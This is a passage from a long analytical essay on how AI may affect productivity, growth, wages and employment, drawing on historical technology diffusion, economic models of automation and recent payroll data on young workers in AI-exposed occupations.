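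That is small for a technology that was already on millions of desks. In 1987 Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate at MIT, joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Sichel argued that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. David agreed but thought this was not a full explanation, because total factor productivity had almost stopped growing: it rose by 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989, down from about 1.4% in the preceding decades. He argued that the United States was in a long transition, and that computerisation in the late 1980s had got about as far as factory electrification had around 1900.

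Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times the purchase price, once support, training and lost time were included. Software makers kept adding features, and staff spent time learning them and producing more elaborate documents. Statisticians also missed some of the benefits, such as being able to book a flight at any hour. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, but it slowed again in the mid-2000s.

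Steam took longer still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts, using growth accounting, estimated in 2004 that steam added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at around 0.4 points in the 1850s and 1860s, once railways and high-pressure engines had spread. Even in Solow's day, computers were adding more to annual growth than steam did in its first sixty years. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity after a delay, which was substantial for steam and electricity.

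A wider sample gives a similar impression. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimates that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Extending the sample to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, lowers the average to 41 years. These averages include rich and poor countries, and they measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, not how long it then took to raise productivity. Newer technologies also arrived sooner, so 45 years is a poor forecast for AI.

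### The argument that AI will take decades too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case that AI will follow this path. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that its transformative effects will take decades. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that people will stay in control of AI and that it will spread through the economy at the pace of earlier technologies. They divide that process into four stages, each with its own speed limits:

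- *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Researchers can slow it by all following the same fashionable idea.
- *Innovation* turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. A model that can do a task most of the time may still be too unreliable to sell.
- *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Users have to learn what it is good for, and in risky work they have to establish that it is safe.
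- *Diffusion*, in their narrower sense of the word, is the process by which organisations, laws and customs adapt. The redesign of factories around motors belongs here.

The stages overlap, and a late one can hold back an earlier one. Developers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but could not put many cars on real roads until they were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's impacts to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that a disappointing new model should not win anybody over to their side. The IMF (2025) also concludes, from the history of steam, electricity and computing, that AI's full economic effect will take time.

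Software engineering is a good test because AI is unusually capable there, programmers have adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe the job as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, then design and write the program, then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer, but they think the outer layers have hardly changed.

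Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. In separate records from programmers who let a tool log their work, only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version the programmer saved. Earlier surveys had found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding took no time, a developer at the bottom of that range could do about 10% more work, and one at the top about two and a half times as much.

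The GitHub result fits the history of electrification well, since more power on its own didn't make factories much more productive either. But the number of releases is a crude measure, because each release may now contain more. The evidence also covers a short period, since programmers took up coding agents in large numbers only in late 2025. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory, software firms should barely have begun to reorganise. American employment of software engineers is still growing, but Federal Reserve economists estimate that it is growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer such jobs than otherwise.

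The main disagreement is over the outer layers. AI is getting better at planning and testing software as well as writing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once a decision can be left to AI, it stops giving a firm any advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They also argue that societies can use law and professional norms to keep a person accountable for the result. The first reply depends on people staying better at the harder decisions. The second describes something societies could choose, but a competitive industry might choose otherwise.

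### What is different about AI

AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, but the history of electrification does not show how much of a forty-year delay this removes. Cheap electricity, machines designed for motors, expensive labour and a wave of factory building all arrived within about ten years, so it is hard to tell which of them firms had been waiting for. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one of the old bottlenecks, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster.

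More than a billion people now use AI, about one in eight of the world's population. No earlier general-purpose technology had so many users so soon. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch in late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor object that many of those 100 million were merely curious, since a year later the figure had apparently only doubled. They add that almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

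Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan cites American survey figures from 2024. About 40% of adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, which might raise labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.9%. Those figures are now old, and hours of use measure chatbots better than agents, which can work while the user does something else. By April 2026 the head of Snap, which makes Snapchat, said that AI generated 65% of the company's new code. Use is therefore very wide and, at least in software, deep, though its depth in most other trades is much less clear.

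The most important difference is that AI may help to carry out its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can help with reorganisation, the step that took longest in the factories. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, translate an old program into a modern language, or teach the staff to use it. Reorganisation is also easier in a new firm. Unit drive spread fastest in new plants because few manufacturers would write off equipment that still worked, and starting a firm around AI today costs far less than building a factory.

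So far there is little sign that AI can do most of the work of reorganising organisations alone. Software firms are the best placed to let AI reorganise them, but the eightfold rise in code has not produced anything like an eightfold rise in finished products. OpenAI has sent engineers to customers such as John Deere to fit its models into their work. In some places, neither easy access to AI nor a capable agent would help much. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay in replacing it is well known.

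Other differences could slow AI down. An AI system is less consistent than a motor and can make mistakes that somebody has to catch. David also noticed that constant improvement in software kept office workers from settling into efficient routines, and AI products change faster than word processors did. On balance, AI will probably raise productivity sooner than electricity did, in perhaps one or two decades rather than four. The whole economy would change in a few years only if AI did most of the reorganising itself.

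### Only two breaks in the growth of output?

Electricity changed daily life enormously, but it did not permanently speed up US economic growth. By David's figures, US total factor productivity grew at close to 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, slightly faster after 1929 than before. Growth might have slowed without electricity.

Some researchers conclude that only farming and industry changed the rate of growth much. Muehlhauser (2017) tracked life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity, and political freedom in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, whose charts make every other event look small by comparison. He chose these measures partly because scholars have tolerable estimates of them going back thousands of years, and he presents the results as personal guesses. The charts are less useful for judging whether growth broke from its earlier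 pattern after about 1800, because on a chart with an ordinary scale, even a quantity that has always grown by the same percentage each year looks flat for centuries and then seems to shoot upward.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson tested for a break more directly by fitting a series of growth rates to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry took over. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. If a third change of that size followed, the world economy would double in three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggested that this might happen.

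David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single smooth curve instead, in 2020. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = a × Y^B

Here Y is world output, and a and B are constants that Roodman estimated from data going back to 10,000 BC. If B is zero, output grows at a constant rate. If B is greater than zero, the growth rate rises with output, as it would if more people had more ideas and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. Suppose B is 1 and output first doubles in 1,000 years. The next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Roodman's estimate of B was above zero, and his central projection had output becoming infinite around 2047, though he did not believe this would happen. Infinite output is impossible, so growth must at some point fall below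 what the model implies, and in recent decades it already has.

Hanson sees the Industrial Revolution as a switch to a new kind of growth, whereas on a smooth curve it was mostly the next stage of an acceleration that had been under way for thousands of years. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) compares the size of the world economy with the time it took to double and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, though the organisation calls the analysis very crude and takes no firm view.

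The answer affects what we should expect from AI. If the Industrial Revolution was a rare switch to faster growth, AI would have to cause another one. If growth speeds up whenever a larger economy produces more ideas, we have to explain why it has stopped speeding up. A likely reason is that families now have fewer children as they get richer, so extra output no longer leads to more people who come up with ideas. AI that could do research might let extra output produce more ideas again, and this would not have to be as unusual an event as the start of farming.

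Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the data can support a smooth curve. In a 2020 essay he argued that estimates of population and output for most of the past 10,000 years are close to guesswork. Scholars typically estimate early output by multiplying a guess about population by an assumed income near subsistence, so the two series are hardly independent. A curve that fits such points neatly may reflect the assumptions behind them. Garfinkel thought a few separate jumps fit the evidence at least as well, which is closer to how most economic historians see the Industrial Revolution. The same doubts apply to Hanson's earliest growth rates, although the jump after 1800 is so large that no plausible correction would remove it.

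Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that general-purpose technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly, because many obstacles delay their effects. AI could be another such technology. But he argues that if AI came to replace human labour in most domains, the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

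Crafts suggests another way AI could reach that scale. He sees the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", which did not bring rapid productivity growth in the short run. Cotton machinery mattered less in the end than a society that kept improving its machinery. AI that mainly sped up research could matter in the same way, though its effect on measured productivity could still be disappointing for years, as steam's was.

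### What a handful of cases can establish

Three general-purpose technologies all took a long time to raise national productivity, and for electricity we know in detail why. This is fairly good evidence that AI's economic effects will lag behind its abilities, but poor evidence of how long the lag will be. David calculated that computers' share of the equipment in use grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, almost the same rate at which electric motors spread from 1899 to 1914 (26.2%). But he warned that such matches are usually coincidence, and that the path of a new technology depends on future policies and business decisions. Historians also choose their cases knowing how they ended, so they rarely include technologies that were expected to bring a transformation but didn't.

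Only two known transformations changed the rate of economic growth by a large factor, or one if the early data are as bad as Garfinkel thinks. One case is enough to show that such a change is possible, but one or two are too few to estimate how likely another is.

Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industrialisation took Britain about a century. "We Must Act Now" describes a change larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, which has no precedent. That counts against the scenario, but less strongly because the causes of the earlier delays may not apply again. Farming and industry spread slowly because people had to be born, learn new skills, save money and put up buildings. A technology that could do most human work might escape some of those limits, but power stations and chip factories would still take time to build.

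## Economic models: could AI change work in every sector?

To see what a machine that could do all human work would do to output and wages, economists have to state assumptions about it and work out what follows. The argument that AI will transform every sector needs five:

1. AI can learn to do any cognitive task.
2. Robots under AI control can do the physical tasks.
3. When employers invent new tasks, machines can do those too.
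4. Machines keep getting cheaper until they cost less than a person.
5. Buyers accept work that a machine has done.

If all five premises hold, a worker who leaves one trade will find machines already at work in the next. That conclusion fails in every occupation where even one premise fails. Few economists doubt a much weaker conclusion, that AI would take over a few tasks in nearly every sector, changing work without ending it, as electric motors did.

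### Tasks that machines might never learn

The case for the first premise starts from the human brain, which does a finite amount of computation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Adding a column of figures takes almost none. Walking across rough ground takes a great deal, although most people find it easier than arithmetic. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, growing computing power will eventually let machines do all of them, but people will always have work if there is always a harder task.

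A finite amount of computation may still be unaffordable, and having enough of it does not mean that developers know how to make AI do the task. In *Discussion*, a comment on a model of AGI by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) warned that some abilities improve very little however much computing a developer uses. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule. The best AI score was 16%, against an average of 62% for people, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. AI systems passed the human average early in 2026. Returns to computing may still diminish, but AI's failure at a task today is weak evidence that it cannot learn to do it.

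The need to check AI's work may be a more lasting obstacle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend less on the cost of automating work than on the cost of having people verify it. A firm whose AI agents do more than people can check will accumulate work that looks useful but isn't. People would therefore keep the jobs of setting goals, checking results and accepting legal liability. This argument holds only while machines are bad at checking one another's work, and in programming they can already write and run many of the tests.

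Robots face a harder version of the learning problem. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that seeing and moving, which people do without effort, use much of the brain and require enormous computation from a machine. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out when physical work would keep people employed permanently. If computing power grows without limit, at least one physical task that economic growth depends on must be impossible for machines, however much computing power they have. If computing power has a ceiling, the task only needs to require a very large amount of it.

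Nobody has shown that any physical task is impossible in this sense, so the cost of robots is a more realistic protection for workers. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but someone has to build, deliver and repair every robot. Electricians and care workers therefore probably have longer than accountants before their work is automated, perhaps many years longer. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought its rapid scenario was unlikely. That scenario included robots that could help in any home or factory by 2030.

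New tasks sustained employment in the past, but Korinek and Suh doubt that such tasks are really new. When firms began hiring "prompt engineers" to write instructions for AI systems, the job consisted of defining a result, writing a draft, reading the output and deciding whether to try again, all of which people had done long before. On this view, a machine that has mastered these skills could also do new jobs that combine them.

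One weakness of that argument is that whether AI takes over a step in a job can depend on the steps around it. The newsletter arpitrage, in *AI*, describes research by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, who treat production as a chain of steps. AI saves the most when the steps it can do follow one another. If a person has to do a step after each one, every handover takes time, and the firm may leave the whole sequence to people even though AI does several of the steps better. Firms can rearrange the steps, as factories rearranged their machines around electric motors, so this delays automation more than it prevents it.

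### How automation can raise wages

Most economists who study automation use a *task model*, which Restrepo developed with Daron Acemoglu. In this model, output depends on many tasks, machines can do some of them, and employers give each task to whichever is cheaper, a machine or a person. Automation displaces people from a task, but it also makes the finished product cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks people still do.

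A surveyor who values houses for mortgage lenders might spend an hour on paperwork and an hour at the house for each valuation. At $60 each, four valuations in an eight-hour day bring in $240, or $30 an hour. If software does the paperwork for $5 a valuation, the surveyor can do eight a day. If competition then pushes the price down to $40, those eight bring in $320. After paying $40 for software, the surveyor keeps $280, or $35 an hour, which is more than before even though lenders pay a third less.

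This only works for every surveyor if lenders want twice as many valuations. If they want only 50% more, a quarter of the surveyors have to leave, which may push down pay in the trades they move to. The outcome also depends on how much the software saves. If it cost $28 a valuation, the price could fall by only $2 or so, lenders would order hardly any more, and nearly half the surveyors would lose their jobs for very little gain to anybody. In a task model, the technologies that hurt workers most are therefore those barely good enough to replace them.

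In 1973 the *New York Times* suggested that cash machines might replace three-quarters of American bank tellers. Instead, the number of tellers grew for decades, until banking moved to the smartphone, because the machines made branches cheaper to run and tellers moved on to services the machines could not provide. Spreadsheets had a similar effect on bookkeepers, as arpitrage recounts. Bookkeeping employment rose at first, then fell as the software improved, while the number of accountants and financial managers grew. In both cases, partial automation helped the workers, but more complete automation hurt them.

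### The wage ceiling

Falling costs are what turn a capable machine into a threat to wages. Suppose a person earns $30 an hour and a machine can do exactly the same work for $120. No employer would choose the machine. Now suppose that its cost halves every year:

| Years from now | Cost of the machine for an hour's work | Most an employer would pay a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 | $120 |
| 1 | $60 | $60 |
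| 2 | $30 | $30 |
| 3 | $15 | $15 |
| 4 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

The machine's cost puts a ceiling on the wage. The worker's pay stays the same for the first two years, even as the ceiling falls by three-quarters. The wage then falls with the ceiling, reaching $7.50 after four years. After five years the ceiling is $3.75, below the US federal minimum wage, so the worker would lose the job instead of taking another pay cut. Stable employment in the first two years would not show that job losses were coming.

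The ceiling applies only when the machine can do all of a person's tasks. Software cut the price of an hour of the surveyor's paperwork to $5, and the surveyor's pay rose because the visit to the house still needed a person.

How fast costs fall depends on chips and algorithms. Chips now improve more slowly than they did. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar rose by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, and by 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have more than made up for this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, or roughly a tripling every year. That is faster than the halving of costs in the example.

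They also cite an estimate that points the other way. For many visual tasks AI could already do in 2024, such as inspecting goods, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving every year cuts a cost about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so automating some of these tasks must have cost vastly more than having people do them. Much of the expense came from building a separate system for each small use, and general models that can interpret almost any picture may have removed a good part of it.

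### Horses and comparative advantage

In the early 1980s, Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, wrote that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's had when tractors arrived. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million by 1960.

The comparison with horses is more uncomfortable if it starts earlier. The number of horses in America grew several times over in the nineteenth century, even as railways took over long-distance haulage, because horses had to carry the extra freight to and from the stations. Like the surveyor's software, the railways did part of the work and raised demand for the rest. Petrol engines then took over the remaining work. Horses could still pull a plough in 1960, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

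Economists usually reply with *comparative advantage*, a principle that Ricardo made famous. It holds that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in the work that requires it to give up the least other output. For example, an AI system might write 200 letters or 100 analyses in an hour, while a person can write 10 letters or one analysis. If the person spends an hour writing letters that the system would otherwise write, the system saves three minutes, enough to produce five more analyses, so the person's work is still useful.

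If a machine can do a person's hour of work in three minutes and its time costs $600 an hour, an employer will pay the person up to $30 an hour. If the machine's time falls to $60 an hour, that limit falls to $3. The person's comparative advantage has not changed, and it still guarantees that they have something to offer, but it does not guarantee a wage they can live on. Similarly, a horse's advantage at ploughing small fields did not cover the cost of feeding it.

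The reply therefore holds for workers as long as machine time is scarce enough that spending it on letters means giving up something valuable. It fails when firms can add machine capacity for less than it costs to support a person. Trade with another country rarely has this problem because that country has a limited number of workers, but anybody with enough chips and electricity can enlarge the AI workforce.

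### Buyers who want a person

The fifth premise, that buyers will accept a machine's work, looks false for some jobs. Thompson and colleagues use the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not replace the Olympic final. Society might also keep priests, judges and lawmakers human even if machines could do their jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that, if there are enough of them, wages could keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

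In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if AI were sufficiently better. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His examples are persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but weaker for a funeral or a football match, where a person's involvement is part of what the buyer pays for.

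Nobody knows how many jobs are like the football match. As people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment, so demand for personal services could grow. But people could want more of a service without wanting a human to provide it. Many already describe AI chatbots as close friends, though ten years ago friendship would have seemed unlikely to be automated. People who had lost other work would also crowd into the nostalgic jobs, as former spinners once crowded into handloom weaving, which would hold down pay unless demand grew very quickly.

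### From small gains to a collapse in wages

Economists who use the same task model reach very different conclusions about AI because they make different assumptions about how much of the work machines will take over.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) assumes that AI will take over only a small share of tasks. He uses a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, which implies that the productivity gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He takes about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks. Cost savings of about 14% on these tasks would raise productivity by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The 23% figure comes from the same computer-vision research that Thompson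 and colleagues cite.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate. Such estimates depend on lists of tasks that AI models could do around 2023, and they leave out new products and faster scientific research. They are reasonable for that generation of AI but much less informative about AI that keeps taking on new tasks.

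Korinek and Suh assume that it does. In their model the most difficult task that machines can do rises exponentially, and the outcome depends on how human tasks are spread along the scale of difficulty. They simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** Tasks have no maximum difficulty, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remainder in each period. Output and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century.
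- **AGI in 20 years.** Tasks have a maximum difficulty, and machines reach it within 20 years. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- **AGI in five years.** The same thing happens sooner, and growth reaches about ten times the business-as-usual rate.
- **A burst, then a long tail.** AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, perhaps most office work, but the rest prove stubborn. Wages collapse and later recover.

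Wages can collapse before machines do everything because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Once there are more workers than those tasks need, some have to compete with machines, and the price of the machines sets the wage for everybody. Wages recover in the fourth scenario because investors keep building machines. When there are enough to do all the automated work, the few tasks that need people become the scarce part of production again. The effect on wages therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could help workers considerably, though society would give up a growing part of its potential output.

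Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy should stay adaptable because these scenarios differ so widely. The simulations show what follows from each assumption about task difficulty, but nobody has measured which one is right.

Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council to the AI company Anthropic, considers the economy after AGI, which he defines as the knowledge of how to use computing power to do every kind of useful work. He separates *bottleneck work*, such as producing food and energy, from *supplementary work*, such as crafts and hospitality. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work, but only if bottleneck work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. In his account, machines therefore end up doing all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a limited number of people would hold back everything else.

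From then on, output grows as fast as computing power. A worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is a general form of the wage ceiling. Since the amount of computing power needed to replace workers stays fixed while the economy grows, labour's share of income falls toward zero.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, and that the world's leading chips could together perform about 10^21 in 2023. On those figures, the chips matched between 1,000 and 100,000 of the world's roughly eight billion brains. If computing power doubled every year from 2023, it would take 16 to 23 years to match all human brains, and people could still earn up to half of all income at that point. Better algorithms could shorten this time a great deal, since software may need much less calculation than a brain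 for the same job.

He also proves that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. Unlike horses, which owned no pastures, workers could always set up a zone without AI and go on working as before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least what they would earn there.

The proof depends on Restrepo's assumption that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land, energy or minerals, its members would have to outbid AI companies for them, and he accepts that wages could then fall. He answers that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but workers who own no land could be worse off. Thompson and colleagues also object that the proof compares full automation with no automation, while workers today already live with partial automation, which may be better for them than either.

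Even if workers gain on average, many could be worse off during the transition. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, it happens gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If a shortage of good algorithms limits it, each breakthrough can affect a whole trade at once. Workers whose last remaining task has just been automated then suffer a sudden pay cut, while those with skills that machines still lack earn a large premium.

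### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford think that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. They reason that production, like a chain, is only as strong as its weakest link. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis would still need people to lift patients, and a builder with unlimited free drawings would still need bricklayers. They quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026).

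Suppose machines could suddenly do a certain set of tasks without limit, at no cost. Let s be the share of GDP that now goes on those tasks. Then output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is close to zero, tasks are like the engine and wheels of a car, and extra engines are no use without wheels. At σ = 1 or more, unlimited supply of a single task would be enough to make output infinite. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third, which is half of what workers earn. The formula gives these one-off gains in output:

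| σ | Unlimited free software | Unlimited free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a little under 20%. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out what office workers would produce if they moved to other jobs. The result also depends heavily on σ, which economists have to estimate from past data. If AI made it easier to work around scarce tasks, the past value would be too low. For example, better diagnosis might mean that fewer patients needed lifting.

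Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gains came from shifting more tasks to machines, which improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, an approach they call heroic. The 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft.

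They then project the economy forward, with AI helping to produce ideas as well as goods. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth speeds up only slowly, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Unless people remain essential for some tasks, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model has broken down.

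Whether machines can do the last few tasks also determines how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100%. But if 3% of tasks always need a person, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that nearly all income goes to the people doing those tasks. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, the two outcomes look almost identical for the next 75 years, so an economist in 2060 could not tell from growth figures which one was coming.

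Jones and Tonetti name tasks that seem likely to need people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. These examples are plausible and mostly physical, so the dispute over weak links depends on what robots can do. A growth explosion needs robots as well as AI that can do office work.

Others think weak links will matter less. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half if AI automates nearly everything, and finds that many of the arguments against it depend on σ being small. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*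 (2026) that bottlenecks are the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI developers do. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey supports this, since experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive.

Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but that the large gains will come late, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Weak links could also bring harm sooner than benefits. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that breaking one link can be enough to break the chain, so a criminal with an AI brilliant only at programming could do great damage by attacking the financial system.

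### From lost wages to political upheaval

If the pessimistic models are right, workers would lose influence as well as pay. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. AI could gradually weaken people's influence, without any system rebelling or anybody planning it, if employers and officials kept choosing the cheaper option.

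Most governments depend on taxing their citizens' incomes and spending, so they have reason to keep people educated, productive and reasonably content. If AI companies came to provide most of the revenue, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their people.

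Workers would also lose bargaining power. A strike works because the employer loses output, so it fails if AI can take over the work the same day. Boycotts lose their force when households account for a smaller share of spending. Young people might stop training for work they expected machines to take, and employers might stop offering the training. Both would speed up the switch to machines.

The state also needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that abuses the population it recruits them from risks mutiny. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, but a government with capable enough machines would need very few to put down a similar revolt.

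One remedy is to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. Kulveit and colleagues object that this wouldn't solve the problem, because people would depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them for taxes, labour or soldiers. They would have to rely on the state continuing to treat them well.

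Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries are another, because they do little paid work and receive large transfers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Established democratic institutions can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among voters who expect to become pensioners, and Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, so neither example shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered.

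*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass job losses could cut consumer spending, frighten investors or bring to power a government that restricts AI, any of which might halt the process.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence so slow that people might hardly notice it while the economy boomed. Open upheaval is more likely earlier, when workers have lost income but can still vote and stop production. It would not require machines that can do nearly everything. The English labourers who rioted in 1830 had lost one seasonal task, while the country's factories were hiring.

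## Labour-market data: what AI has done to jobs so far

American employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the main studies find no sign that AI has reduced total employment. The best evidence that AI has reduced work for any group is that employers now hire people in their early twenties less often for office jobs that AI can partly do.

### The gap among young workers

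In August 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. By November they had raised the figure to 16%. Miners once used canaries to detect gas, and the title suggests that beginners may be the first workers AI harms.

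The evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The latest version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), follows the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. The main measure of exposure comes from ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to the tasks in each occupation, with software developers scoring high and cleaners low.

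Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both sets had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the other set's 110. This is the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

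The 13% and 16% came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19%. By the simpler measure that gave the 19%, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and widened to 19% over the next eleven months.

Experienced workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total, which rose by about 6%. Unlike young women when telephone exchanges went automatic, these young workers have not made up the loss in other occupations. Across all occupations, employment fell by about 2% among 22- to 25-year-olds and grew in every older age group.

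The gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as elsewhere. A count of layoffs would miss most of this effect, and unemployment claims can also miss it because people with little work history often can't claim benefits.

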